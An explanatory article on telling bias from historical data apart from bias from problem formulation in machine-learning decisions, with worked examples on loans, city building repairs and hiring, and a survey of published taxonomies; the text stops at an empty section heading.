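# Bias from historical data and bias from problem formulation: how to tell them apart and where to fix each

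## What a model learns from and what it is asked to do

Algorithmic bias is an unfair difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, for example when a lender's software turns down reliable borrowers from one group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Many such systems use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. The rule can be unfair because the past cases leave some people out or record them wrongly, which is called historical-data bias. It can also be unfair because the developers set the program to predict or maximise the wrong thing. This is called problem-formulation bias, and it would produce the same unfair result even if the records were complete and accurate. The two kinds of bias can look identical from the outside, but they need different repairs.

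### A loan model from start to finish

Supervised learning is the most common kind of machine learning in decisions about people, and a bank deciding on loan applications is an example that has all its parts. The setup here follows *Algorithmic Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that uses lending as one of its two running examples.

The bank begins with data on its past customers. The features are facts that the bank knew about each customer at the time of the application, such as income, employment and credit history. The label is 1 if the customer repaid the loan and 0 if they defaulted. The target variable is the quantity that the labels record, in this case repayment.

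Training is a search for a formula that turns a person's features into a score between 0 and 1. The score should be close to the real share of people with those features who repay. Developers compare formulas using a loss function, which measures how wrong each one is. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes assigns a loss of −log(*s*) to a customer who had score *s* and repaid, and −log(1−*s*) to one who had score *s* and defaulted. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the customer repaid and about 2.3 if the customer defaulted. Training adjusts the formula to make the average loss over all past customers as low as possible.

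A group that makes up 2 percent of the records supplies 2 percent of the terms in that average, so a formula can do badly on the group and still score well overall. Predictions are also scored only against the recorded labels, so if the file wrongly lists a customer as a defaulter, a formula that predicts default for people like that customer scores better on that record.

The bank needs a rule for turning scores into decisions, either a threshold (lend to everyone whose score is at least *c*) or a ranking (sort the applicants and lend from the top until the money runs out). The right threshold depends on what the bank wants. Suppose it earns 1,000 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 9,000 on each default. The expected gain at score *s* is 1,000*s* − 9,000(1−*s*), which is positive only when *s* is above 0.9. A credit union with the same earnings and losses that also counts 2,000 dollars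 of benefit to the member from each repaid loan would break even at 0.75. Even if both lenders use the same records and scores, applicants who score between 0.75 and 0.9 would get a loan from the credit union and a refusal from the bank. The loss function and the decision rule together make up the objective.

Along this chain, people choose the target, the features, the loss, the threshold and the actions to consider. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a lender could offer different interest rates or terms, where most models allow only yes or no. The choice of target is easy to overlook because the target tends to sound like a plain fact. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that lenders constructed "creditworthiness" in order to extend credit successfully, and that it is not an intrinsic property of a person. In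 practice, teams negotiate these choices. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans. Passi and Barocas found that the definition of the problem stayed open to change throughout, and that the people involved rarely considered ethics explicitly when working it out.

Other features of the model come from what happened before anyone started building it. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If earlier loan officers refused nearly everyone with a certain profile, the records contain few or no outcomes for that profile, a problem called selective labels. The developers can extrapolate from other customers or assume that the old refusals were right. Mitchell and colleagues warn that extrapolation can perform poorly and consider the assumption unlikely to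 hold. They also note that immigrant communities, at least historically, were more likely to borrow through informal channels, so measures of past repayment that cover only formal banks leave out the informal loans people repaid.

Choices and inherited data cannot always be cleanly separated. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, so what looks like a plain record of the past already reflects someone's judgement about how long it should count.

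The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student loan lender Earnest Operations had failed to reduce the risk that its underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement agreement defines such models as systems that make predictions or decisions "for given human-defined objectives". This definition covers the choice of task as well as the data.

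### Two meanings of "bias"

*Five views on the foundations of data science* says that bias "has perhaps become the most useless word in data science". The problem is that the word has at least two meanings, and people switch between them.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a shop whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. This kind of bias need not put any social group at a disadvantage. In public debate, however, "bias" usually means a difference between groups that people find objectionable.

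Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a case in which a bank has perfectly accurate income figures for all its applicants. If employers have systematically paid women less, the figures will reflect that difference, and a model that uses them may give women lower scores without any statistical error. Whether to call that result unfair is a moral question that measuring income more precisely won't answer.

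From here on, "bias" means an unfair difference between groups. Statistical errors can cause bias, but they go by their own names, such as sampling error or measurement error. A "disparity" is a measured gap between groups, for instance in approval rates, before anyone has judged whether it is justified.

### How the distinction arose

Legal scholars distinguished these two sources of bias early. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article in the California Law Review, explains how automated decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. Their *Written Testimony* (2015) summarised the argument a year earlier for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. It treats "defining the problem" and "learning by example" as separate steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

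Defining the problem comes first because a computer cannot search for "good" employees until someone has said what "good" means in terms of a measurable property. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each candidate definition may hit protected groups harder or more lightly. Learning by example has different weaknesses. If an employer consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model that trains on those decisions can reproduce the pattern. And if the employer hired few people from some group in the first place, there will be few examples from which to learn what success looks like in that group. (The testimony adds two further problems, features too coarse to show who is capable and features that track group membership, as well as deliberate discrimination behind a neutral-looking model.)

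Passi and Barocas later explained why the choice of target matters so much. The chosen quality may be spread less evenly across groups than another that would have served the employer equally well. It may be harder to predict for some groups from the available features. Or the records of it may be less accurate for some groups, as when police data use arrests to stand for crime. The arrest example shows that bias from problem formulation and bias from historical data can overlap, because whoever picks a target also picks a set of records, including any errors in them.

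The question reached a much larger audience in June 2020 through a blurred photograph of Barack Obama. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a system that generates a sharp picture of a face from a low-resolution one. Given the Obama picture, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered that dataset bias does not explain all the harms these systems cause. The exchange soon became as much about who listens to whom as about machine learning. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected it.

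LeCun's position was better than his critics allowed. He said he had never written "*only* when data is biased", and he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective function and the deployment. His claim was about how much each contributes. Engineers used to design features by hand, building in their own assumptions, whereas modern networks learn features from raw inputs, and the choice of network type does not bias the output toward a certain type of person. That leaves the data as the most likely main source. PULSE provided evidence for this. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that the system's own developers blamed racially imbalanced training data, and that when they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent.

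Gebru's argument went beyond any one system. In a tutorial that week, quoted by VentureBeat, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and that it is also about society. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning teacher, gave perhaps the clearest example in *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter prompted by the quarrel. He imagined a system that helps payday lenders optimise their interest rates, with flawless data and a model that discriminates against nobody. In California such a lender could charge 459 percent on a two-week, 100-dollar loan. Black Americans use these loans disproportionately, so a system that works exactly as intended would still hurt them most. The data has no error to correct, because the harm comes from the goal the lender gives the system.

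Much of the dispute goes away once we recognize that a model's output depends on both its data and its objective. LeCun's Senegal example keeps the objective fixed and changes the data. It is a good argument that the data made a difference, but it doesn't show what would happen if the data stayed fixed and the objective changed. PULSE's objective was to produce a realistic face that shrinks back to the same blurred pixels. A white face that does so fully meets that objective, because nothing in the objective requires the face to be the right person's.

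One participant, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, did argue from the objective. He wrote that if a model is trained on the whole American population with a squared-error loss, almost everyone will look white, but with an absolute-error loss, more people might look black. He is right that the loss changes the answer on identical data, but it is doubtful that absolute error favors the minority. If ten faces fit a blurred image, seven light-skinned (coded 0) and three dark-skinned (coded 1), the single guess with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.3. The guess with the lowest absolute error is the median, 0, which is the majority's value, so in this simple case absolute error is worse for the minority.

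LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often each category of sample appears during training, can be described either as better data or as a different loss function. Showing a case to the model three times as often has the same effect on the average loss as multiplying that case's loss by three. Another participant objected at the time that this remedy was also an algorithmic choice.

The most direct published reply to the slogan came the next year. In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, Hooker (2021) argued that a trained model can amplify the bias in its dataset, not merely reflect it, and that some design choices amplify it more than others. Her best argument is that resampling or reweighting the data is expensive and works only if the developers know in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and have full labels for those features and all their proxies.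 *Bias in the Machine*, a later article on AI ethics, adds that developers rarely meet these conditions. Changing the model's design may be far less of a burden.

Hooker's argument that model design can amplify bias doesn't rule out the data as a source, because a model can only amplify bias that already exists. Model design is also a narrower issue than the one Barocas and Selbst raised, because a team can choose the best possible architecture and loss and still predict the wrong quantity.

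### One gap, either cause

Suppose the bank approves 60 percent of applicants from group A and 45 percent from group B, although the two groups would repay equally often. Perhaps many people in group B have repaid informal loans that don't appear in any credit file. Then the remedy is to find records of those repayments, which should raise group B's scores and narrow the gap.

But perhaps the bank trained its model to predict profit per customer, and people in group B ask for smaller loans, which earn less interest. The profit figures are complete and correct, so collecting more data on group B gives the bank a more precise estimate of their lower profitability but doesn't narrow the gap. An American health-care algorithm had this kind of fault because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. A bank can also make the opposite mistake. If its real problem is missing repayment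 records, even a careful redefinition of the target won't supply them.

The usual check on a model's quality does not distinguish the two kinds of bias. Developers hold back some of the past cases and see how well the model predicts their labels. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same faulty process labelled both the training and test cases, the result shows how well the model predicts the label but does not show how well it predicts the true outcome. The profit model would also pass, because it does predict profit. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, caution that not all problems come from the data and that the right remedy may not be clear even after developers have identified a problem. A bank with the profit model could spend a year buying better data and still approve 45 percent of group B.

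## A taxonomy of the two kinds of bias and the cases between them

Before the bank spends any money, it needs to know which kind of bias it has. It can usually tell by asking whether the gap would close if every applicant had a complete and accurate record and the label and objective stayed the same. If the gap would close, as with the missing informal loans, the bias comes from historical data. If the gap would remain, as with the profit model, the bias usually comes from the problem formulation. But groups sometimes do differ in the thing that matters, and then a gap can remain after every improvement to the data and the target.

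The construct of interest, Y∗, is what the decision-maker cares about, such as how ill a patient is or how many defects a building has. The label is Y. When nobody can observe the construct directly, developers use a proxy, which is a target variable that stands in for it.

The table sorts common faults by whether they come from the historical data or the problem formulation. In its examples, a city can afford to repair only some of its buildings and wants to repair the ones with the most defects. It ranks the buildings with a model, and the ranking puts district B at a disadvantage.

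| Side | Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing or under-represented people | The records contain too few cases from a group, or untypical ones | The file covers few buildings in B |
| Data | Mismeasured features | The inputs are less accurate or less complete for one group | Many buildings in B have the wrong construction date |
| Data | Label measurement bias | Errors in recording the intended quantity differ between groups | Inspectors overlook half of the defects in B |
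| Data | Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected | Inspectors visited only the buildings that a manager picked |
| Formulation | Construct gap | The label stands for something other than the construct of interest | The model predicts complaints |
| Formulation | Wrong task type or loss | The model answers a different question about the right quantity | The model predicts whether a building has any defect, and the city needs to know how many |
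| Formulation | Omitted goals | The objective leaves out something the decision-maker values | The ranking ignores how many people live in each building |
| Formulation | Wrong decision rule | The scores are good, but the rule turns them into bad decisions | The city repairs every building above a low score, in order of application, until the money runs out |

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines construct gap and label measurement bias. With a construct gap, the label and the construct of interest are different things by definition, so even a perfectly recorded label does not record the construct. A college that wants students who will succeed, but predicts their grade average, has a construct gap. With label measurement bias, people try to record the construct itself but make errors that differ between groups. Pulse oximeters, the clips that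 estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients about three times as often as in white patients. A model that learns from those readings to adjust a ventilator has the right target, but it could adjust the ventilator wrongly or too late for Black patients.

Li and colleagues also list "human labeling bias", in which the people who assign the labels systematically disfavour a group. It has no row in the table because it can belong to either kind of bias. If people are asked the right question but give prejudiced answers, the bias is a measurement error. If a company uses past promotions as its measure of skill, its managers' prejudices still affect the labels, but there is also a construct gap.

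Selective labels differ from ordinary under-representation because the people may all be in the dataset, with their features, and only some of their outcomes are missing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they suspect of having a disease, so nobody knows how many of the others had it. A model can look accurate on the tested patients and do much worse on all the patients who come in.

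### Two districts and 400 repairs

An invented example shows how bias from historical data and bias from problem formulation can produce the same decisions. Districts A and B have 1,000 buildings each: 200 with no defects, 200 with one, and so on up to 200 with four. The city can repair 400 buildings. If it knew how many defects every building had, it would repair the 400 worst, which are the 200 in each district with four defects.

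Suppose the city ranks buildings by complaints. Tenants in A make one complaint per defect. Tenants in B, who may fear their landlords or have given up on the city, make 0.7 on average. Or suppose the city ranks by the defects in its inspectors' records, and the inspectors missed half of the defects in B. Each building then gets one of these scores:

| Actual defects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
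| Complaints, district A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Complaints, district B | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Recorded defects, district A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Recorded defects, district B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Under either ranking, the top 400 are the buildings in A with three or four defects, so District B gets no repairs. The worst buildings in B score 2.8 on complaints and 2 on recorded defects, both below the 3 that a less dangerous building in A scores. Someone who saw only the list of repairs could not tell which ranking the city had used. The total also looks reasonable, because the list fixes 1,400 defects and the best possible list would fix 1,600.

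Better records fix the system based on inspections but not the one based on complaints. If the city sends more careful inspectors to B, the worst buildings there go from 2 to 4, and each district gets 200 repairs. The complaint log already contains every complaint anyone made, so the city could check every entry and still send all 400 repairs to A.

Now suppose that the city has perfect inspection records, but its developers train the model to predict whether a building has any defect. The 1,600 buildings with at least one defect all tie for first place. If the city picks 400 of them at random to repair, it will reach about 100 of the 400 worst buildings and miss the other 300. Districts A and B would each get about 200 repairs, so comparing the districts would not reveal the problem. The same mistake would hurt district B if its 800 defective buildings had four defects each and the 800 in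 A had only one. The model would still split the repairs about evenly, although all of the worst buildings would be in B.

### Splitting the error into three

The example can be made more exact by writing the model's error as a sum. Let x be everything the file says about a building, and let f(x) be the model's score. E_train[Y|x] is the average label among training cases with those features. E_pop[Y|x] is the average label among all the buildings with those features that the city will score, supposing that each of them had a label. E_pop[Y∗|x] is the average of what the city really cares about. If all of these are on one scale, here by counting each complaint as one defect, then

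f(x) − E_pop[Y∗|x] = (f(x) − E_train[Y|x]) + (E_train[Y|x] − E_pop[Y|x]) + (E_pop[Y|x] − E_pop[Y∗|x]).

Call the three differences on the right the estimation gap, the selection gap and the target gap.

The estimation gap exists because the model learns from a limited number of cases, and it is the only gap that shrinks with more data of the same kind. It affects small groups most. Suresh and Guttag point out that pregnant people may make up only 5 percent of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, so even perfect sampling leaves the model with little to learn from about them. Some of the estimation gap can remain however much data there is. A formula may be too simple when the same feature means different things in different groups, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. Their example is a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where words that a general-purpose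 tool would classify as aggressive were sometimes lyrics by a local rapper. The choice between squared and absolute error, which changed the best guess for the blurred face, also affects the estimation gap.

A selection gap appears when the cases in the training data differ from other cases with the same recorded features. For example, a set of buildings in B might have identical features, but half have four defects each and half have none, so the true average is 2. The landlords of the bad buildings turn inspectors away three times out of four, and the other landlords always let them in. One in five inspected buildings is therefore a bad one, so the average in the training data is 0.8 and the selection gap is −1.2. Inspecting ten times as many buildings in the same way would make the city more certain of the 0.8 without reducing the gap.

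The target gap for the worst buildings in B is also −1.2 when the city uses complaints (2.8 against 4), and it is −2 when the city uses the inspectors' records. Collecting more cases changes neither figure. The figures have different causes, so it helps to split the target gap once more. Let Q be the quantity the label is supposed to record, free of recording errors. Then E_pop[Y|x] − E_pop[Q|x] is the recording error, and label measurement bias is a difference in this error between groups. E_pop[Q|x] − E_pop[Y∗|x] is the construct gap. For complaints, Q is 2.8, so the whole shortfall is a construct gap. For inspections, Q is 4, so the whole shortfall is recording error. The border between historical-data bias and problem-formulation bias falls between these two parts of the target gap, which helps to explain why people argue about it.

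Suresh and Guttag's earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), adds that purely random measurement errors cancel out with enough data. This is true of label errors that average to zero, but random errors in a feature weaken its apparent link to the outcome at any sample size.

More data can also make matters worse. Suppose that a rough early model gives the worst buildings in B a score of 3, which is 1 too low. As the city adds more of its inspectors' records, the score settles at 2, and the error doubles. Li and colleagues produced this effect in an experiment with American census records of who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They supposed that a developer wanted to predict something else, such as people's contribution to the economy, and simulated this construct by changing women's labels at random until equal shares of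 women and men had positive ones. The developer started with 10 income labels and acquired up to 200, using a method that picks cases partly for their expected effect on fairness. As the data grew, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the income labels but widened when measured against the simulated construct, with women receiving the less accurate predictions.

A second experiment, on offensive language in tweets, showed the same pattern, but Li and colleagues had deliberately used the label from the most biased rater available for each tweet. The two experiments establish that extra data can widen a gap while seeming to close it, but not how often this happens in practice.

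District B can still get nothing when all three gaps are zero, because the sum compares f(x) with the best prediction the features allow, and for some groups that prediction is poor. If the file for B is so poor that its buildings all look alike, the best possible score for each is 2, the district's true average. All 400 repairs then go again to the buildings in A with three and four defects. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a related problem in hiring. Suppose women applicants do more public service, which matters for the outcome but is missing from the features. Other features that differ between men and women then stand in for it, so rewriting an application to change the applicant's gender changes the score, even if the labels are unbiased. The paper warns that missing features and biased labels often look the same in practice, and that a hiring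 penalty usually blamed on biased records may have come from missing features.

The rest of the objective comes in later, when the city uses the scores. Suppose the scores count defects perfectly, and each building in B houses twice as many people as one in A. Ranking buildings by defects gives each district 200 repairs, while ranking them by defects times residents gives all 400 to B. Measuring the model's error can't favour either ranking, because the scores are perfect in both.

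### When a label is both data and part of the question

A column of labels combines recorded facts with somebody's choice of what to measure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that looks for good employees and counts those who are rarely late as good. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. This can happen even when the attendance log is accurate, because the label also reflects the company's decision to define good employees as punctual ones.

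Changing what a question means can change the labels, even if its wording stays the same. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) varied only the definition of media bias and found that the labels changed. It concludes that two datasets are not comparable just because both carry the label "media bias". The available columns in a dataset also help shape the question. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) examines how this happens as data scientists connect the data they already have to their broader aims.

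For this reason nobody can find label bias from the data alone. Li and colleagues define it relative to a construct of interest. Label bias exists if P(Y∗ = Y), the probability that the label matches the construct, differs between groups. The city's complaint log is an excellent label for deciding how many people should answer the phones, but a biased one for deciding where to send repair crews. Whether a sample is biased also depends on its use. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observe that driving data from Pittsburgh may be unbiased for a self-driving car that stays in Pittsburgh but biased for one that will travel across the United States.

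The formula misses some label bias. Suppose the label is wrong for 10 percent of each group, but every error favours people in group A and harms people in group B. The probability of a match is 90 percent in both groups, so by the formula there is no label bias. Li and colleagues' description in words, a mismatch that works differently across groups, covers this case and is the better definition.

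Since the label depends on a purpose, anyone can redescribe a construct gap as a measurement error. Someone who calls complaints "a noisy measurement of defects" is describing the city's choice of the wrong target as a fault in its data. Suresh and Guttag similarly describe arrests as a mismeasured version of crime because police patrol some communities more heavily. A practical test is whether someone could correct the entries without changing what the column means. An inspector can go back to B and find the defects that a colleague missed, but if someone added complaints that tenants never made, the log would no longer be a log of complaints. If a file already lists every arrest correctly, a city that wants to know about crime needs another source.

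The dividing question has no clear answer when earlier decisions changed the outcomes, a source of bias that *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls "intervention effects". If the city repaired the most dangerous type of building last year, those buildings now have few defects, and a model trained on this year's accurate records will rank them as safe. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank whose older software sets interest rates. If it charges one group more, more of that group will default, and the bank will have a complete and truthful record of defaults that it helped to cause. A complete record would have to include what would have happened under a different decision, but each case shows only one outcome.

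### Where published schemes put the choice of label

Several well-known classifications of bias have no separate category for the choice of label. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) has three categories: preexisting bias from society, technical bias from the design, and emergent bias that appears once people use the system. Choosing a label fits best under technical bias, which includes attempts to turn human constructs into something a computer can handle. Danks and London list five sources of bias, from training data to misinterpretation by the user, and none of them is the choice of label. The closest is misinterpretation, which they illustrate with an imagined monitoring system that computes a person's "surveillance value". This could mean the chance that the person is doing something suspicious now or the person's resemblance to past offenders. A user who mistakes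 one for the other encounters a construct gap after the system has been built.

Other schemes treat the choice of label as a data problem. Suresh and Guttag's "measurement bias" covers choosing labels as well as collecting them, so the complaint log and the careless inspectors would share a category. The objective falls under "learning bias", and misuse of a finished model under "deployment bias". Their "historical bias" means injustice in the world that perfectly accurate data reflect, which is different from historical-data bias. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, call bias from the choice of features and target "specification bias". They place it under data generation, but place the loss function under learning. They add that some specification bias is unavoidable, because avoiding it entirely would mean observing everything. *Underrepresentation, Label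 Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes data bias profiles for the EU's AI Act, cites the American health-care algorithm as a case of label bias in data. Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed that algorithm, also called changing its label a change to the data.

Most of these schemes follow the order in which a team works, and teams usually choose a label while they assemble the data. That order helps a team review its own project but is less useful for choosing a repair, because people who hear that they have a data problem tend to collect more data. Suresh and Guttag avoid this by separating the sampling step from the step that turns a construct into a label. In one of their examples, a researcher improves a heart-attack model's results for women by adding more women's records, but a colleague who tries the same with a hiring model trained on human ratings sees no improvement. Their framework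 places the first fault in the sampling and the second in the label, although most people would call both data problems.

Guerdan and colleagues come closest to the division used here. They describe two steps, a measurement model that links the construct of interest to recorded data and a prediction model that learns to predict those data. The usual check on held-back cases tests only the second step. To examine the first, they recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A perfect prediction of the inspectors' records would still miss half of the defects in B, so the Oracle Test groups careless inspectors with complaints, while the dividing question separates them. The test is therefore good at exposing a problem with the label, but someone still has to decide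 whether to correct the records or replace the target. Their classification also differs from the division used here, since it puts measurement error and selective labels together as sources of "target variable bias".

A more basic objection is that no clean line separates the two kinds of bias. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness. In its documentation, *Fairness in Machine Learning* says that the causes of unfair behaviour are hard to tell apart, can occur together and often make one another worse. Fairlearn therefore defines unfairness by its harm to people, not by its causes. Mixed cases are common. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard datasets from fairness research for proxy labels, selection problems and effects of an institution's own policies. Every dataset had at least one of the three, and about 60 percent had all of them.

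Fairlearn's choice makes sense for deciding whether a system is unfair, because you can do that without knowing the cause. Repairing the system does require knowing the cause, and faults that occur together can still have separate remedies. Suppose that the city ranks buildings by complaints and its clerks also lose half of the complaints from B. The worst buildings in B score 1.4. Recovering the lost complaints improves the data and raises those scores to 2.8, but B still gets no repairs because the buildings with three defects in A score 3. Anyone who looked only at the repairs would conclude that the clerks had done no harm. The objection is right that it often makes no sense to say what share of a disparity comes from the data and what share from the target. But in this city, the clerks' mistakes and the choice to rank by complaints are separate faults, and someone has to fix both.

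## First step: write down the goal, the target and the alternatives

In the example of the two districts, complaints were clearly the wrong target because the city had said it wanted to repair the buildings with the most defects. Organisations often state their goals more vaguely, and then nobody can tell whether the target fits the goal. So before testing anything, an investigator should write down what the system is for, what it predicts and what else it could have predicted.

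*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) does part of this for eight systems already in use. One is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The paper lists maltreatment as the construct of interest, and the target as placement in foster care or several referrals within two years. Comparing the two shows that the tool predicts how other people will respond to a family, which may differ from how the parents treat the children.

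### A record for one hiring decision

The record below adds the loss, the decision rule and some alternative targets. It is for an invented furniture chain that wants software to help choose sales staff.

| Entry | The furniture chain's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision to improve | Which two applicants to hire for a new shop |
| Construct of interest | How much a person contributes to the shop, including sales, help to colleagues and customers who come back |
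| Label | How many months each past employee stayed |
| Origin of the label | Payroll dates, which do not separate people who quit from people whose shop closed |
| Loss | Squared error in months |
| Decision rule | Rank applicants by predicted months and hire from the top |
| Other defensible targets | Monthly sales; the supervisor's rating; total sales over the whole time in the job |

The chain should fill in the construct before the label. If it starts from the payroll dates, it will be tempted to decide that it wanted loyalty all along. It should also record the label's origin on a separate line, because faults in the data often show up there. In the chain's data, an excellent salesperson whose shop closed after four months counts as a failure.

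The loss, or how a team scores its models, can change what people experience. One data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* ran a team that built software to grade school essays from 1 to 6. The team adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the field, and its model almost never gave a 6. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The team then chose a measure that balanced accuracy against leaving some chance of a perfect score.

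The alternatives matter because a disparity is easier to excuse if every reasonable target would have produced it. In *FairTargetSim*, Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024) suggest that employers can find alternative targets by asking several managers which employees are good and weighting their answers differently, or by combining measures such as tenure, sales and years to promotion.

### Four applicants for two jobs

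Suppose that four people apply to the furniture chain, and that its models are so good that every prediction will come true.

| Applicant | Months in the job | Monthly sales | Supervisor's rating (out of 5) | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | $12,000 | 4.2 | $432,000 |
| Beth | 30 | $20,000 | 3.3 | $600,000 |
| Carl | 20 | $28,000 | 3.5 | $560,000 |
| David | 12 | $35,000 | 4.4 | $420,000 |

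If the chain defines a good employee as one who stays, it hires Ana and Beth. If it uses monthly sales instead, it hires David and Carl, so two men replace two women even though no prediction was wrong. It would hire David and Ana based on supervisor ratings, and Beth and Carl based on total sales.

Each of these targets favours some people in its own way. Tenure favours people with few other job offers and counts against anyone who leaves because the shop treats them badly. Sales depend on which department a person works in. If the chain usually puts women in bedding and men in sofas, its tills will correctly record lower sales for women. Wang and colleagues add that a single measure such as sales leaves out politeness to customers and help to coworkers, and that ratings are often subjective.

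Wang and colleagues mention one-year retention as a possible target for hiring flight attendants. That target would leave all four applicants tied, just as predicting "any defect" left the city's buildings tied.

FairTargetSim is an online simulator that lets people compare two definitions of a good employee, using real data from cognitive tests. For each definition, users set sliders for how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint matter. The simulator then draws 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15 percent of scorers under that definition and trains a model to find similar people. Gala and colleagues report that changing the definition often makes a major difference to who gets selected, for example by gender. This shows that the choice of definition can matter, but because users make up the definitions, it doesn't measure how much the choice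 matters for the targets employers use.

### How a car-loan project changed its target

Passi and Barocas followed the car-loan project from its business goal to its final target. One of them worked as a data scientist on the corporate team during the six months of fieldwork, though not on this project. A company they call CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying, so a manager asked for better-quality leads.

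Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, which turned the task into matching people with dealers. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and the rest had little incentive to start.

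The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10 percent of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts proposed a shortcut based on market analysis and word of mouth, which suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The target became whether a person's score was above 500.

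Even this was too hard to predict. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether it helped, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

CarCorp made these changes because of missing data, the law and awkward number ranges, not because anyone had concluded that credit scores were a better measure of a good lead. Yet the change of target would have affected who got a loan. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' existing preferences, including their prejudices. The cut-off would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, even people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might have brought dealers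 customers they usually overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which is fairer. A written list of alternatives would at least have made CarCorp notice that it was choosing between them.

This was one project at one company. Passi and Barocas picked it because the changes were easy to see, but they observed similar dynamics in several other projects there. *Measurement as Bricolage* makes it look less like an exception. In its interviews, 15 data scientists in education and health care described making do with whatever data they had (*bricolage* is French for this sort of improvising). They wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it measured the intended concept, but also predictable, simple, usable with few resources and easy to transfer to other places.

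They held some of these standards more firmly than others. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One used a minimum of 0.7 on a common scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Validity has no such cut-off, and they relaxed it when it interfered with their work. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The model's inputs were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything useful. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a tool for clinics.

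Improvising also produced better targets. One data scientist revised a definition of disease in pets 20 to 30 times, checking the misclassified animals with a vet each time. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease after realising that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. This problem, known as selective labels, had been hidden by the model's good accuracy figures.

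*Measurement as Bricolage* therefore opposes making teams commit to a target before training. It recommends setting a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that teams can't quietly lower the standard for validity later. The furniture chain can use its record in the same way. It may change its target as often as it likes, as long as it notes the reason each time and checks the new target against the construct it first wrote down.

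### What happens when trying a new target is quick

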